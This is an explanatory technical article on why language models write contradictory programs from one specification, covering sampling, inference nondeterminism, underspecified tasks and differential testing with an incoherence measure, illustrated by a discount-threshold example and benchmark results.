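# Contradictory code from the same specification: how language models disagree with themselves and why developers miss it

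## What counts as a contradiction between two generated programs

A large language model can write a program from a specification, which is a description in ordinary language, often only a few sentences long. If a developer sends the same specification to the same model twice, the model may write two programs that return different results for the same input. The programs contradict each other if only one of those results can be right. Most developers send the request once, so they have no sign that a second request would have produced an incompatible program.

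### From one specification to many possible programs

A language model writes a program one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats until the program is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token. A different pick changes the probabilities of all later tokens, so two requests with identical wording can produce different programs.

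In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) represent a model's possible responses to a task description *d* as a probability distribution over programs *π*. Each request draws one program, called a sample, from that distribution. Because the model has no single program for the task, one can ask whether a given sample is correct or how probable a correct sample is, but not whether "the model's program" is correct. This definition doesn't depend on the model's internals, so Valentin and colleagues extend it to coding agents, which edit files, run tests and work through a task in many steps.

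Take an online shop that needs a function to compute what a customer pays. The specification reads: "Give a 10% discount on large orders. The threshold is 100." One sample might be this Python program:

```python
def price(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

Another might be this one:

```python
def price(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
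    return total
```

The programs differ by one character. Both charge 80 for an order of 80 and 135 for an order of 150. For an order of exactly 100, the program with `>=` charges 90 and the program with `>` charges 100. If order totals run in whole cents from 0.00 to 200.00, the two programs charge the same amount for 20,000 of the 20,001 possible totals.

Both programs fit the specification because it is underspecified, meaning that it allows more than one reading of the intended behaviour. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 families of such descriptions, each compatible with two rules. One family, like the shop's discount, leaves open whether a value equal to the threshold counts. When the description stated which rule to use, the two largest models in the study, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, implemented that rule in every trial across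 all 20 families. The models could therefore write code for either rule, but the underspecified descriptions did not tell them which one to use.

The shop's owner shouldn't be blamed for careless drafting. Mitsui (2026) points out in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* that a request for the volume of a sphere doesn't say what a negative radius means, and that a requirement that settled every such question would already be the program. The model has to write one comparison or the other, and nothing in the finished program marks where it made the choice.

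### Four ways in which two programs can differ

Some differences are only in wording. One sample might call a variable `total` where another calls it `amount`, or one might have comments where the other has none. The computer does the same work in both cases.

Other samples differ in their algorithm, the sequence of steps they follow. A discount program can compare the total with 100, or it can look up the discount rate in a list of thresholds. Sorting programs can differ more deeply. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring items until the list is in order, while merge sort sorts smaller portions and combines them, but both return the same sorted list. The choice may still matter, since merge sort is far faster on long lists. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) classes bubble sort as a violated requirement when the developer asked for merge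 sort, but the two programs' results don't contradict each other.

Two programs, *p* and *q*, are behaviourally equivalent if they return the same output for every input, even if their code differs. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, write this condition as *p*(*i*) = *q*(*i*) for every input *i*. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, so Dai and colleagues estimate it by running the programs on generated inputs and comparing the outputs. This can miss differences that the chosen inputs don't reveal. For example, the two discount programs would look equivalent if tested only on totals of 80, 150 and 400.

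When two programs return different outputs, the specification may permit both. Dai and colleagues give the example "return a positive element of a given list". For a list containing 1, −1 and 3, one program may return 1 and another 3, and both have done what the developer asked. Such a task is inexact, meaning that it accepts more than one result for at least one input. Dai and colleagues treat a task as a relation, a set of acceptable input-output pairs. The task is exact if every input appears with only one output, and a program is correct if every pair it produces is in the set. An exact task can therefore have many correct programs, all behaviourally equivalent, while an inexact task can have correct programs that disagree.

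Two programs generated from the same specification contradict each other when they give different results on the same input and only one result can be right. The discount programs contradict each other because an order of 100 can have only one price, whatever pricing rule the owner has in mind. A shop that charged 90 for that order on one page and 100 on another would have a fault.

Underspecified and inexact tasks are easy to confuse because in both cases the text is compatible with several outputs. The text of an underspecified task has several readings, and the person who wrote it wants, or will come to want, only one of them. An inexact task has a clear reading, and the person would accept any of several results. The text alone does not always show which case applies. Liang and colleagues use the request "Remove duplicates from a list". Given 3, 1, 3, 2, a program that keeps the order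 of first appearance returns 3, 1, 2, and a program that sorts returns 1, 2, 3. The difference is harmless if the developer only wants to count the distinct values afterwards, but it is a contradiction if the list is a queue of customers, because sorting puts people in the wrong place in line.

### Whether a disagreement proves an error

Valentin and colleagues make a stronger claim, that if two generated programs behave differently on the same input, at least one of them must be incorrect. They prove it in an earlier version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025). Suppose the task has one correct function, *f*\*, and two samples compute functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ that return different values for some input *x*. If both were right at *x*, both would return *f*\*(*x*), so at least one must be wrong. This argument is the basis for their measure,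 incoherence, which is the probability that two independent samples give different results on a random input.

The argument does not show which program is wrong, and both may be. A third discount program might take 10% off only the part of the order above 100, so that an order of 150 costs 145. Another program might charge a flat 140 for the same order. The two disagree, and both are wrong if the owner wanted 135. If three programs give three different results for the same input, at least two of them must be wrong.

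Valentin and colleagues assume that each description has one correct, deterministic program, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input. Dai and colleagues object that this requires a description both unambiguous and exact. Their counterexample is a programming contest problem. A program receives a string containing question marks and a target string, and must replace each question mark with a lowercase letter so that the target becomes a subsequence, meaning that its letters appear in order, possibly with others between them. If no replacement works, the program must report that. For the string "??" and the target "a", any of the 51 two-letter strings containing an "a" is valid, so one program can return "aa" and another "ab", and both are correct.

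The objection is valid. The claim does not hold in general, and exceptions are not rare. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that about 30% of programming contest problems have more than one correct output, even though contest authors describe their tasks more precisely than most people describe theirs to a model. When a task has several correct outputs, a tool that compares raw outputs will raise false alarms.

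Inexact tasks can also produce real contradictions. In the same contest problem, the string "ab??e" and the target "abcde" have only one valid result, "abcde". Programs with GPT-4o's most common error on this problem instead report that no replacement exists. Dai and colleagues estimated the probability of this error at 0.23, and that of a correct program at only 0.07. A correct sample and one with this error therefore contradict each other on this input, while two correct samples can differ harmlessly on "??". A comparison should check whether both results are acceptable for the given input, not just whether they are equal.

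Whether the description must be unambiguous depends on whether the shop's owner already has a rule in mind. If so, that rule fixes one price for an order of 100. A program that charges the other price is wrong, however well it fits the words, and the claim of Valentin and colleagues holds even though the specification is ambiguous. If the owner has never thought about an order of exactly 100, there is no correct price yet. Mitsui describes such decisions as having no correct answer until a person supplies one, because a practitioner might choose either convention. The two discount programs still contradict each other, because the shop cannot adopt both rules, but neither is wrong until the owner chooses. Such a contradiction is evidence of an open question more than of a bug. Dai and colleagues' theory does not cover this case, because it allows inexact descriptions but assumes that none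 is ambiguous.

### The missing oracle

To tell which of two disagreeing programs is wrong, a tester needs an oracle, which is any means of knowing the correct result. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester can judge that answer only by knowing that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400 to be a leap year. The calendar rule settles this case, but for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Barr, Harman and colleagues note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automated oracle, a human has to determine whether the observed behaviour is correct.

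This difficulty doesn't show up in research benchmarks, because their makers supply the oracle. The two collections that Valentin and colleagues used, HumanEval with 164 tasks and a hand-checked version of MBPP with 426, include a reference program for every task. Developers seldom have one, since someone with a trusted program would have little reason to request another, except when rewriting old code or translating it into a new language. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that even in the benchmarks, some task descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference programs incorrect.

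Testers have partial substitutes, such as checking that a program does not crash or that its output meets some general condition, like a discounted price never exceeding the original total. Both discount programs pass those checks. Testers can also run two programs that should agree and treat any difference as a possible bug, a technique called differential testing. Comparing samples from a language model is an easy way to do this. Mughal and Bilal rank agreement among programs from one model below agreement with an independently written program, because the assumption that the programs are independent is weaker. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence, but prices of 90 and 100 still disagree even if one model wrote both programs.

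The specification often serves as an oracle, but here it doesn't specify what should happen for an order of exactly 100, so a person has to decide, and it isn't always obvious who. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing (2025)* rejects the common assumption that a software system has a single true oracle, because one engineer or user may disagree with another about what behaviour is correct. As a practical compromise, it accepts the judgement of whoever proposed the code change. In the shop, the sales manager and the accountant might disagree about an order of 100, so someone must have the authority to settle it.

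### Contradictions and the published types of hallucination

Researchers call model output a hallucination when it looks plausible but has no basis in the request or in reality. They commonly sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. *Drowzee* (2024), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, lists three types of conflict: with the user's input, with the context (earlier parts of a long response or conversation), and with known facts. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted this scheme to code after examining 3,120 generated samples. In their version, code can conflict with the stated requirement, the surrounding code, or real-world knowledge such as how a software library works.

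Liu and colleagues count only explicit conflicts as hallucinations. In one of their examples, the task states that the second value of a number sequence is 3, and a program sets it to 1. Another program for the same task starts correctly but tries to use a value it has not yet computed, which they class as an ordinary error. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, instead ask whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without replacing what it relies on. They class a wrong boundary in a real algorithm as an error and a call to a software package that does not exist as a hallucination.

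Neither discount program fits these types of hallucination. Both are consistent with the sentence "The threshold is 100", neither conflicts with the code around it, and neither relies on anything invented. If the owner had written "orders of 100 or more", a reviewer could have rejected the program with `>` without seeing the other one. With the original wording, a reviewer who judges one output at a time, as all these schemes require, can pass both programs, because the conflict exists only between them. Context conflict is the closest type, but it concerns text within one response or conversation, and two separate samples don't share that context.

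Two programs can also contain the same hallucination without contradicting each other. Dasu and colleagues asked 17 models to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that does not exist, and 16 of them wrote code for it. Two programs that both try to load the missing package fail in the same way, so comparing their behaviour reveals no contradiction.

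## How one specification leads to incompatible programs

### The random choice of each token

A model often describes a function before writing it. For the shop's specification, one sample might open with the comment "Apply a 10% discount to orders of at least 100" and another with "Apply a 10% discount to orders of more than 100". The comment is part of the model's input at every later step. When the program reaches the comparison, `>=` has a probability close to 1 in the first sample, and `>` does in the second. The software only adds tokens and never changes earlier ones, so a single word in a comment can determine whether an order of exactly 100 gets the discount. A model that writes out its reasoning first can revise the choice there, but the program will usually follow whatever rule the reasoning ends with.

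Suppose that after "orders of", the model gives "at" a probability of 70% and "more" a probability of 30%. These probabilities come from scores, called logits. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the software computes its probability as

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. The odds between two tokens at temperature *T* are therefore their odds at temperature 1, raised to the power 1/*T*. Here the odds at temperature 1 are 70/30, or about 2.33. At 0.6 they become 2.33 to the power 1.67, which is about 4.1. At 0.2 they become 2.33 to the power 5, which is about 69.

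| Temperature | "at least 100" | "more than 100" | Chance that two samples use different rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.6 | about 80% | about 20% | about 32% |
| 0.2 | about 99% | about 1% | about 3% |

A lower temperature makes the programs more consistent but not more correct, and it makes the contradiction harder to find by repeating the request. If the owner wants the discount only above 100, 30% of samples have the right rule at temperature 1, but only 1% to 2% do at temperature 0.2.

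Developers can't change the temperature of many current models anyway. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature developers send. Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI applications, advises sending a temperature to GPT-5.1 and later models only when reasoning is off.

### Differences that remain at temperature zero

The formula can't be used at temperature zero because it would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token at every step, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, yet the same request often produces different programs because the scores vary slightly from one run to the next.

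The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. Just above 1, BF16 can only represent numbers about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same result.

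Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the changing order of additions to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software chooses an order to suit the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server. A developer can't see or control this. The common explanation, that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once and finishes them unpredictably, is incomplete, because a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times gets the same result to the last bit. Fixing the seed of the random number generator doesn't stop the order from changing, since a seed only makes the sampling repeatable, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

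LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports how much outputs varied in tests of SGLang, software for serving language models. The developers put prompts into random batches and ran each test 50 times. In normal mode, most tests gave between 2 and 5 different outputs, and the worst gave 18. In deterministic mode, every test gave exactly one.

Rounding can change the chosen token only when the top two scores are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured this in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They compared the model's scores at 32,640 steps when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%. At all 62, the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart, which corresponds to odds of about 51 to 49. When they ran the texts alone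 a second time, nothing changed. In a separate comparison of number formats, BF16 produced 320 changes, FP16 (a more precise 16-bit format) produced 45, and FP32 produced none.

By these measurements, rounding would almost never overturn a 70 to 30 preference directly. Those odds correspond to a gap of 0.85 between the scores, while 99.9% of the shifts in BF16 were no larger than 0.375. Rounding could still change the discount rule indirectly, by flipping a near-tied word earlier in the text, which would change the odds for everything after it. A long output has many places where this can happen. On a set of school maths problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the answers differed by at least one token between the two batch sizes. After they trained the model to make its preferences more decisive, the share fell to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell somewhat.

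Yuan and colleagues tested larger models, and included programming tasks. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which write out long reasoning before answering. Each model answered every task under greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. On the three programming sets, taken from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the share of tasks whose output was not identical in all 12 set-ups was:

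| Number format | Two reasoning models | Two other models |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 100% | 73–100% |
| FP32 | 11–30% | 0–7% |

In one example from the study, a reasoning model's answers diverged at a token where one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. With BF16, outputs on the programming tasks first diverged after an average of 32 to 55 tokens, depending on the model and the task set.

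These percentages count any difference in text, including a renamed variable or a reworded sentence of reasoning, so they aren't rates of contradiction. Accuracy is a better guide to behaviour, and it varied much less. On the programming sets, its standard deviation across the 12 set-ups in BF16 was between 0.4 and 2.3 percentage points. The 9% variation highlighted in the paper's summary comes from a maths competition with only 30 problems, where one answer is worth more than 3 points. Still, accuracy can only change if some task passes its tests in one set-up and fails them in another, so some of the differing outputs must have been programs that behaved differently. The study doesn't report how many, and changes in accuracy can understate the number because gains on some tasks can offset losses on others.

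Engineers can remove this variation by running the model in FP32, which roughly doubles memory use and running time, or by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The shop would then get the same discount program every time, even if that program has the wrong rule.

### Small changes to the request

A developer who asks again rarely sends the same text. They may rephrase a sentence, change a number or ask from a different file. The model's input also includes text the developer didn't write for this request, such as earlier messages, instructions built into the coding tool and the contents of other files. If the shop's code already contains `if quantity >= 10` for another discount, the model is probably more likely to write `>=` again. The model therefore starts from different probabilities, even if the developer thinks of both requests as the same.

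In *Turbulence*, Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson (2023) tested the effect of changing only the fixed values in a request, mostly numbers. They wrote 60 question templates and filled each with 100 different sets of values. Five models, including GPT-4 and two small versions of CodeLlama, answered every question five times at their default temperature and five times at temperature zero. One template asked for a program that returns the sum of the first *p* positive multiples of a given integer. With *p* = 51, the smaller CodeLlama model wrote a correct program. With *p* = 56, it wrote one that added up the multiples found among the numbers from 1 to 56. For the integer 10, that program returns 150 instead of 15,960. The two programs were written for different values of *p*, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they rely on incompatible readings of "the first *p* multiples".

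Depending on the model and temperature, between 21 and 50 of the 60 templates had at least one correct answer and at least one set of values for which all five attempts failed. Honarvar and colleagues suggest that this pattern reveals gaps in the models' reasoning, but chance could explain part of it. If a model solves every version of a question half the time, it has a 1 in 32 chance of failing a given version five times in a row, so it would fail all five attempts on about three of 100 versions. Five failures at temperature zero aren't much stronger evidence than one, because the attempts are nearly identical. The CodeLlama example still shows that an apparently irrelevant number could have a large effect in 2023.

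In *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording by altering the tasks in three benchmarks and giving them to ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In one version they made the vocabulary vaguer, such as by replacing "sort" with "arrange" or renaming a parameter from `delimiter` to `filler`. In another they added typing and formatting errors. On HumanEval, where both models started at about 96% accuracy, the vaguer wording lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 6.7. Typing errors lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 3 points and did not lower Claude Sonnet 4's. On MBPP, vaguer wording lowered every model's accuracy by between 1.5 and 3.2 points.

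Rewording a task can also lead a model to solve a problem it had failed. Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, searched automatically for rewriting rules that add no information to a task. One rule turns "1 ≤ n ≤ 10⁵" into "n is at least 1 and at most 100000". Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 72 of 300 LiveCodeBench problems in their original wording. After another model reworded those 72 using the rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 26 of them. For each of the 26, it had written one program that failed the tests and one that passed, from two descriptions with the same meaning.

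The result doesn't show that the new wording was clearer, because any change of wording gives the model another attempt, and some attempts will succeed by luck. The researchers didn't try neutral rewordings for comparison. They also reworded only the problems that the model had failed, so they didn't measure how many successes the same rewording rules would have turned into failures.

### Gaps in the specification and slips in execution

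When two samples disagree, the specification may have left the point open, or it may have settled the point and the model got it wrong. The two cases can look identical in the programs' outputs. If two programs price the same order at 90 and 100, the cause is a gap in the specification under the shop's original wording, but a model error if the wording is "orders of 100 or more".

In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite the tasks of HumanEval and MBPP to introduce three kinds of flaw. An incomplete version leaves out something essential, an ambiguous version has more than one reading, and a contradictory version makes conflicting demands. One original task is for a function "to get the n smallest items from a dataset". The incomplete version is for a function to "get items from a dataset", and the ambiguous version is for one "to select the smallest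 of a data group". The contradictory version specifies the n smallest items "but return one item only". Five researchers reviewed the rewritten tasks and judged 85% of them natural and 93% to contain the intended flaw. The team corrected the rest by hand.

Seven models then wrote one program for each version, and the benchmarks' original tests decided whether it was correct. These are the percentages of tasks that two of the models solved:

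| Model and benchmark | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 38.6 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 50.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 14.7 |

Some of the failed programs were reasonable. The tests check for what the original task intended, so they fail any program that follows another reading of the rewritten task. Some contradictory versions are almost impossible to pass. For example, one original task asks for the length of a text as a number, and its contradictory version asks for the length as text, so a program that follows the new wording fails the tests. The very low scores for contradictory tasks are therefore a poor measure of the models' ability.

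The type of failure also changed. On HumanEval, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran normally but gave a wrong result rose from 24% for the original tasks to 54% for the incomplete, 65% for the ambiguous and 89% for the contradictory ones. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a triangular prism, which the ambiguous version describes as a "three-sided form stretched across a distance". The resulting program calculates the area of a triangle and ignores the length. It runs without an error message, so a developer would have to check the result to notice the mistake.

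Larbi and colleagues also link each flaw to particular types of crash. They argue that incomplete tasks lead to structural errors such as broken syntax, while ambiguous ones lead a program to look for data that isn't there. The evidence is thin. Of the 3,114 crashes they counted, 2,573 were mismatches between kinds of data. The claim about ambiguous tasks rests on 69 crashes of two types, and incomplete tasks caused slightly more crashes of one of those types than ambiguous tasks did.

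Newer models lost fewer points, though the alterations were also milder. In a third set of altered tasks, Akli, Cordy and colleagues removed one requirement from each description, such as a sorting order or a limit on the input. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points on HumanEval, but only 4.0 and 1.5 points respectively on LiveCodeBench. The researchers attribute the smaller losses on LiveCodeBench to the worked examples in its descriptions, which often imply the missing requirement. In the shop's case, adding the example "an order of 100 costs 90" would resolve the ambiguity without any change to the sentence about the threshold.

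Both studies took one greedy output per task, so they measured how often the models missed the original intention, not how often samples from the same model disagreed. Measuring disagreement takes several samples per task. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examines this disagreement on underspecified versions of the same benchmarks.

A slip can be fixed with information that already exists. A tester can compare the program with the specification, and the model can correct its code when given a failed test. Taking the majority result of several samples also helps, provided that most samples are right. But when the specification leaves a rule out, neither comparison nor voting can show which rule the owner wants. If the model writes "at least 100" in 70% of samples and "more than 100" in the other 30%, a majority of 11 independent samples will use "at least 100" about 92%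 of the time. An owner who wants "more than 100" would get the right program 30% of the time from a single sample, but only about 8% of the time from the vote. A failed test can help with a gap, but only because whoever wrote the test has already decided what an order of 100 should cost.

To close a gap, someone has to make the decision and add it to the specification. This works well when the missing rule is simple, as in the trials by Liang and colleagues, where the two largest models followed every rule in the description. The developer can also tell the two causes apart by stating the disputed rule and requesting several new programs. If the programs now agree on that rule, the gap was probably the cause. If some still charge 100 for an order that should cost 90, the model is making slips.

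Asking a model to find the gap by reading the specification is less reliable. Akli, Cordy and colleagues had models sort descriptions into sound ones and three kinds of defective ones, and scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Without examples to learn from, GPT-5-mini scored 0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.36. A much smaller model they trained for the task scored 0.75, but it too had the most trouble telling complete descriptions from those with a missing requirement. A missing requirement is harder to spot than a vague word or a typing error because the sentence still reads well without it.

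Many failures involve both a misread description and faulty code. *From Failing to Passing* treats rewording as the remedy for the first and error messages as the remedy for the second, and reports that the two fix largely different problems. Its figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest more overlap. Of the 72 failed LiveCodeBench problems, the rewriting rules fixed 26, and rewriting the description using the error message fixed 21. Using the error message first and then the rules fixed 32, so about 15 problems must have been fixable by either method. Fixing a program by rewording its description is therefore weak evidence that the original description caused the failure.

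## Finding contradictions by running several programs on the same inputs

In differential testing, a developer runs all the programs on the same inputs and looks for different results. This is more reliable than comparing the code by eye. A developer might notice that one of the two discount programs has `>=` where the other has `>`, but among ten longer programs, most differences would be harmless and the one that matters would be easy to miss.

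### Drawing programs, making inputs and grouping the results

Valentin and colleagues automated this comparison in a tool called DiffTrust. The tool sends the task description to a model *m* times, ten by default. It also specifies the function's name and parameters so it can call every program the same way.

DiffTrust then generates inputs by starting from a few realistic ones, called seeds, and changing them a little at a time. This is a form of fuzzing, which means testing a program on many automatically generated inputs. Each change preserves the input's type, so a number stays a number. The tool may increase or decrease a number by 1 or 10, delete or replace a character in a text, or swap two elements of a list. Random inputs would be a poor choice for the shop because the two rules differ only at a total of 100, one of 20,001 possible totals, and a thousand random totals would include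 it only about 5% of the time. DiffTrust can reach 100 from an order of 150 by subtracting 10 five times.

A language model can write the seeds after reading the specification. For the shop, it would probably suggest an order of 100, because that number appears in the specification. In their experiments, Valentin and colleagues instead used the benchmarks' own test inputs as seeds, because a model's programs might do better on inputs that the same model wrote.

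The last step is to run every program on every input and group the programs whose results all match. Suppose the owner tries a different model, and seven of its ten programs use `>` while three use `>=`. On five inputs, they charge:

| Order total | 80 | 99 | 100 | 101 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven programs with `>` | 80 | 99 | 100 | 90.90 | 135 |
| Three programs with `>=` | 80 | 99 | 90 | 90.90 | 135 |

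The order of 100 splits the programs into two groups, known as behavioural clusters.

### Incoherence and its relation to error

The number of clusters doesn't show how often the disagreement would matter in use. For that, Valentin and colleagues define two probabilities. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be two programs drawn independently for the same description, let *X* be a random input, and let *f*\* be the correct function. Then

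incoherence: *I* = P(Π₁(*X*) ≠ Π₂(*X*))

error: *E* = P(Π₁(*X*) ≠ *f*\*(*X*))

Unlike error, incoherence can be measured without knowing the right results. Both depend on how likely each input is, which should ideally reflect how people will use the program. Suppose that 2% of the shop's orders come to exactly 100, perhaps because customers add items until they reach the threshold. If the ten programs represent the model's behaviour, two programs drawn at random from the model follow different rules with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Two such programs disagree only on orders of exactly 100, so incoherence is 0.42 × 0.02 = 0.0084.

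Incoherence can never be more than twice the error. Since at least one of two disagreeing programs must be wrong, the probability of a disagreement is no greater than the probability that the first program is wrong or the second one is. The probability that either of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

*I* ≤ P(Π₁(*X*) ≠ *f*\*(*X*)) + P(Π₂(*X*) ≠ *f*\*(*X*)) = *E* + *E* = 2*E*.

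The shop's error must therefore be at least 0.0042, whichever rule the owner wants. If the owner wants no discount at exactly 100, three of the ten programs are wrong on 2% of orders, and the error is 0.006. If the owner wants the discount at 100, the other seven are wrong on those orders, and the error is 0.014. Both errors are above the bound, so the bound doesn't show which rule the owner wants.

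When wrong programs agree with each other, the bound can be far below the share of programs that are wrong. If a share *e* of the programs gives the same wrong result on an input and the rest are correct, two programs disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If 90% are wrong, this probability is 0.18, and the bound shows only that at least 9% are wrong. If all of them give the same wrong result, they never disagree, which a later section covers. Even when every wrong program gives a different result, the bound can't exceed 50%, because it is half of the incoherence.

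Clusters give a tighter lower bound on the error. At most one result is right for each input, so at least as many programs are wrong as fall outside the largest cluster. In the shop example, at least three of the ten programs are wrong on orders of 100, so the error is at least 0.006. The true error equals this bound if the majority follows the owner's rule.

DiffTrust estimates incoherence by comparing one randomly chosen pair of programs on each input. It may pick the same program twice, which will agree with itself. With ten programs, this happens in a tenth of the pairs, so the estimate is on average 10% too low. Of the 90 pairs of different programs in the shop, 42 (47%) follow different rules, which raises the incoherence to 0.0093. The proof doesn't require the two draws to be independent, so this figure also gives a valid, slightly higher bound of 0.0047 for the ten programs.

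### How many programs are enough

Suppose a tester repeatedly draws two new programs and one new input and checks whether the results match. If incoherence is at least *ε*, the chance that *N* such trials all show agreement is at most (1 − *ε*)^*N*. To keep that chance below *δ*, the tester needs

*N* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *ε*).

For *ε* = 1% and *δ* = 5%, *N* is 299. For the shop's incoherence of 0.0084, *N* is 356, which would take 712 programs. Measuring the incoherence takes more trials than detecting it. Valentin and colleagues give ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²) as the number of trials needed to get within *ε* of the true value with probability 1 − *δ*. At 95% confidence, that is 738 trials for a margin of 5 percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of 1 point.

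The same arithmetic applies when a developer compares each new program with the first one on a fixed set of inputs. If about 300 programs in a row produce the same outputs as the first, the developer can be 95% confident that the next one has at most a 1% chance of producing different outputs. With only ten matches in a row, that upper limit rises to 26%, because 0.74 to the power 10 is about 0.05.

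In practice, Valentin and colleagues draw ten programs once and reuse them for every input, because requests to a model cost much more than running a short program. The formulas assume new programs in each trial, so their guarantees don't apply. Adding inputs shows more precisely how these ten programs behave, but not how other programs the model might have written would behave. If 5% of a model's programs contain a certain bug, all ten programs will be free of it 60% of the time, and no number of inputs can then reveal it.

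### How many errors disagreement reveals

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 and earlier on HumanEval and MBPP. For each task, they drew ten programs at temperature 0.6 and ran them on 1,000 inputs. They also compared the programs with the benchmark's reference program to find errors. Among tasks with at least one observed error, their detection rate is the share on which the programs disagreed with each other. It averaged 69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval across the 16 models.

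They report no false alarms, but only because they count the reference program's result as the only right one, even on inexact tasks.

When the programs agreed, they were more likely to be right, but far from certain to be. On MBPP, the average error was 30% over all tasks and 19% over those without disagreement. On HumanEval, it was 11% and 5%. These averages hide large differences between models:

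| Model | Detection rate, MBPP | Detection rate, HumanEval | Error on all HumanEval tasks | Error on HumanEval tasks without disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 48% | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that made many mistakes, agreement was strong evidence of correct code. For Claude 4 Opus on HumanEval, it was almost no evidence, since the error rate was nearly the same with or without agreement. The method worked worst for the two models with the fewest errors on that benchmark. A low error rate doesn't fully explain this, because DeepSeek R1's error rate on HumanEval was only slightly higher, at 7.2%, but its detection rate was 75%, and its error rate on tasks without disagreement was 1.8%. The method depends on how much a model's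 mistakes vary from one sample to the next.

Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with no observed error and by the share with no disagreement. The first ranking corresponds to pass@1, a standard benchmark score for how often a model's first program is correct. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They conclude that disagreement can reliably replace reference programs when ranking models. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that consistently repeats its mistakes would rank too high. The models also ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 4 Opus, and even a rough measure can rank models that differ so much. On MBPP, Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest average incoherence, but DeepSeek R1 had the lowest average error.

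For GPT-4o, they varied one setting at a time:

| Setting | Detection rate, MBPP | Detection rate, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 programs | 40% | 33% |
| 5 programs | 64% | 58% |
| 10 programs | 72% | 70% |
| 25 programs | 77% | 83% |
| 50 programs | 81% | 82% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 54% | 56% |
| Temperature 1 | 81% | 76% |
| 100 inputs | 68% | 66% |
| 10,000 inputs | 74% | 72% |

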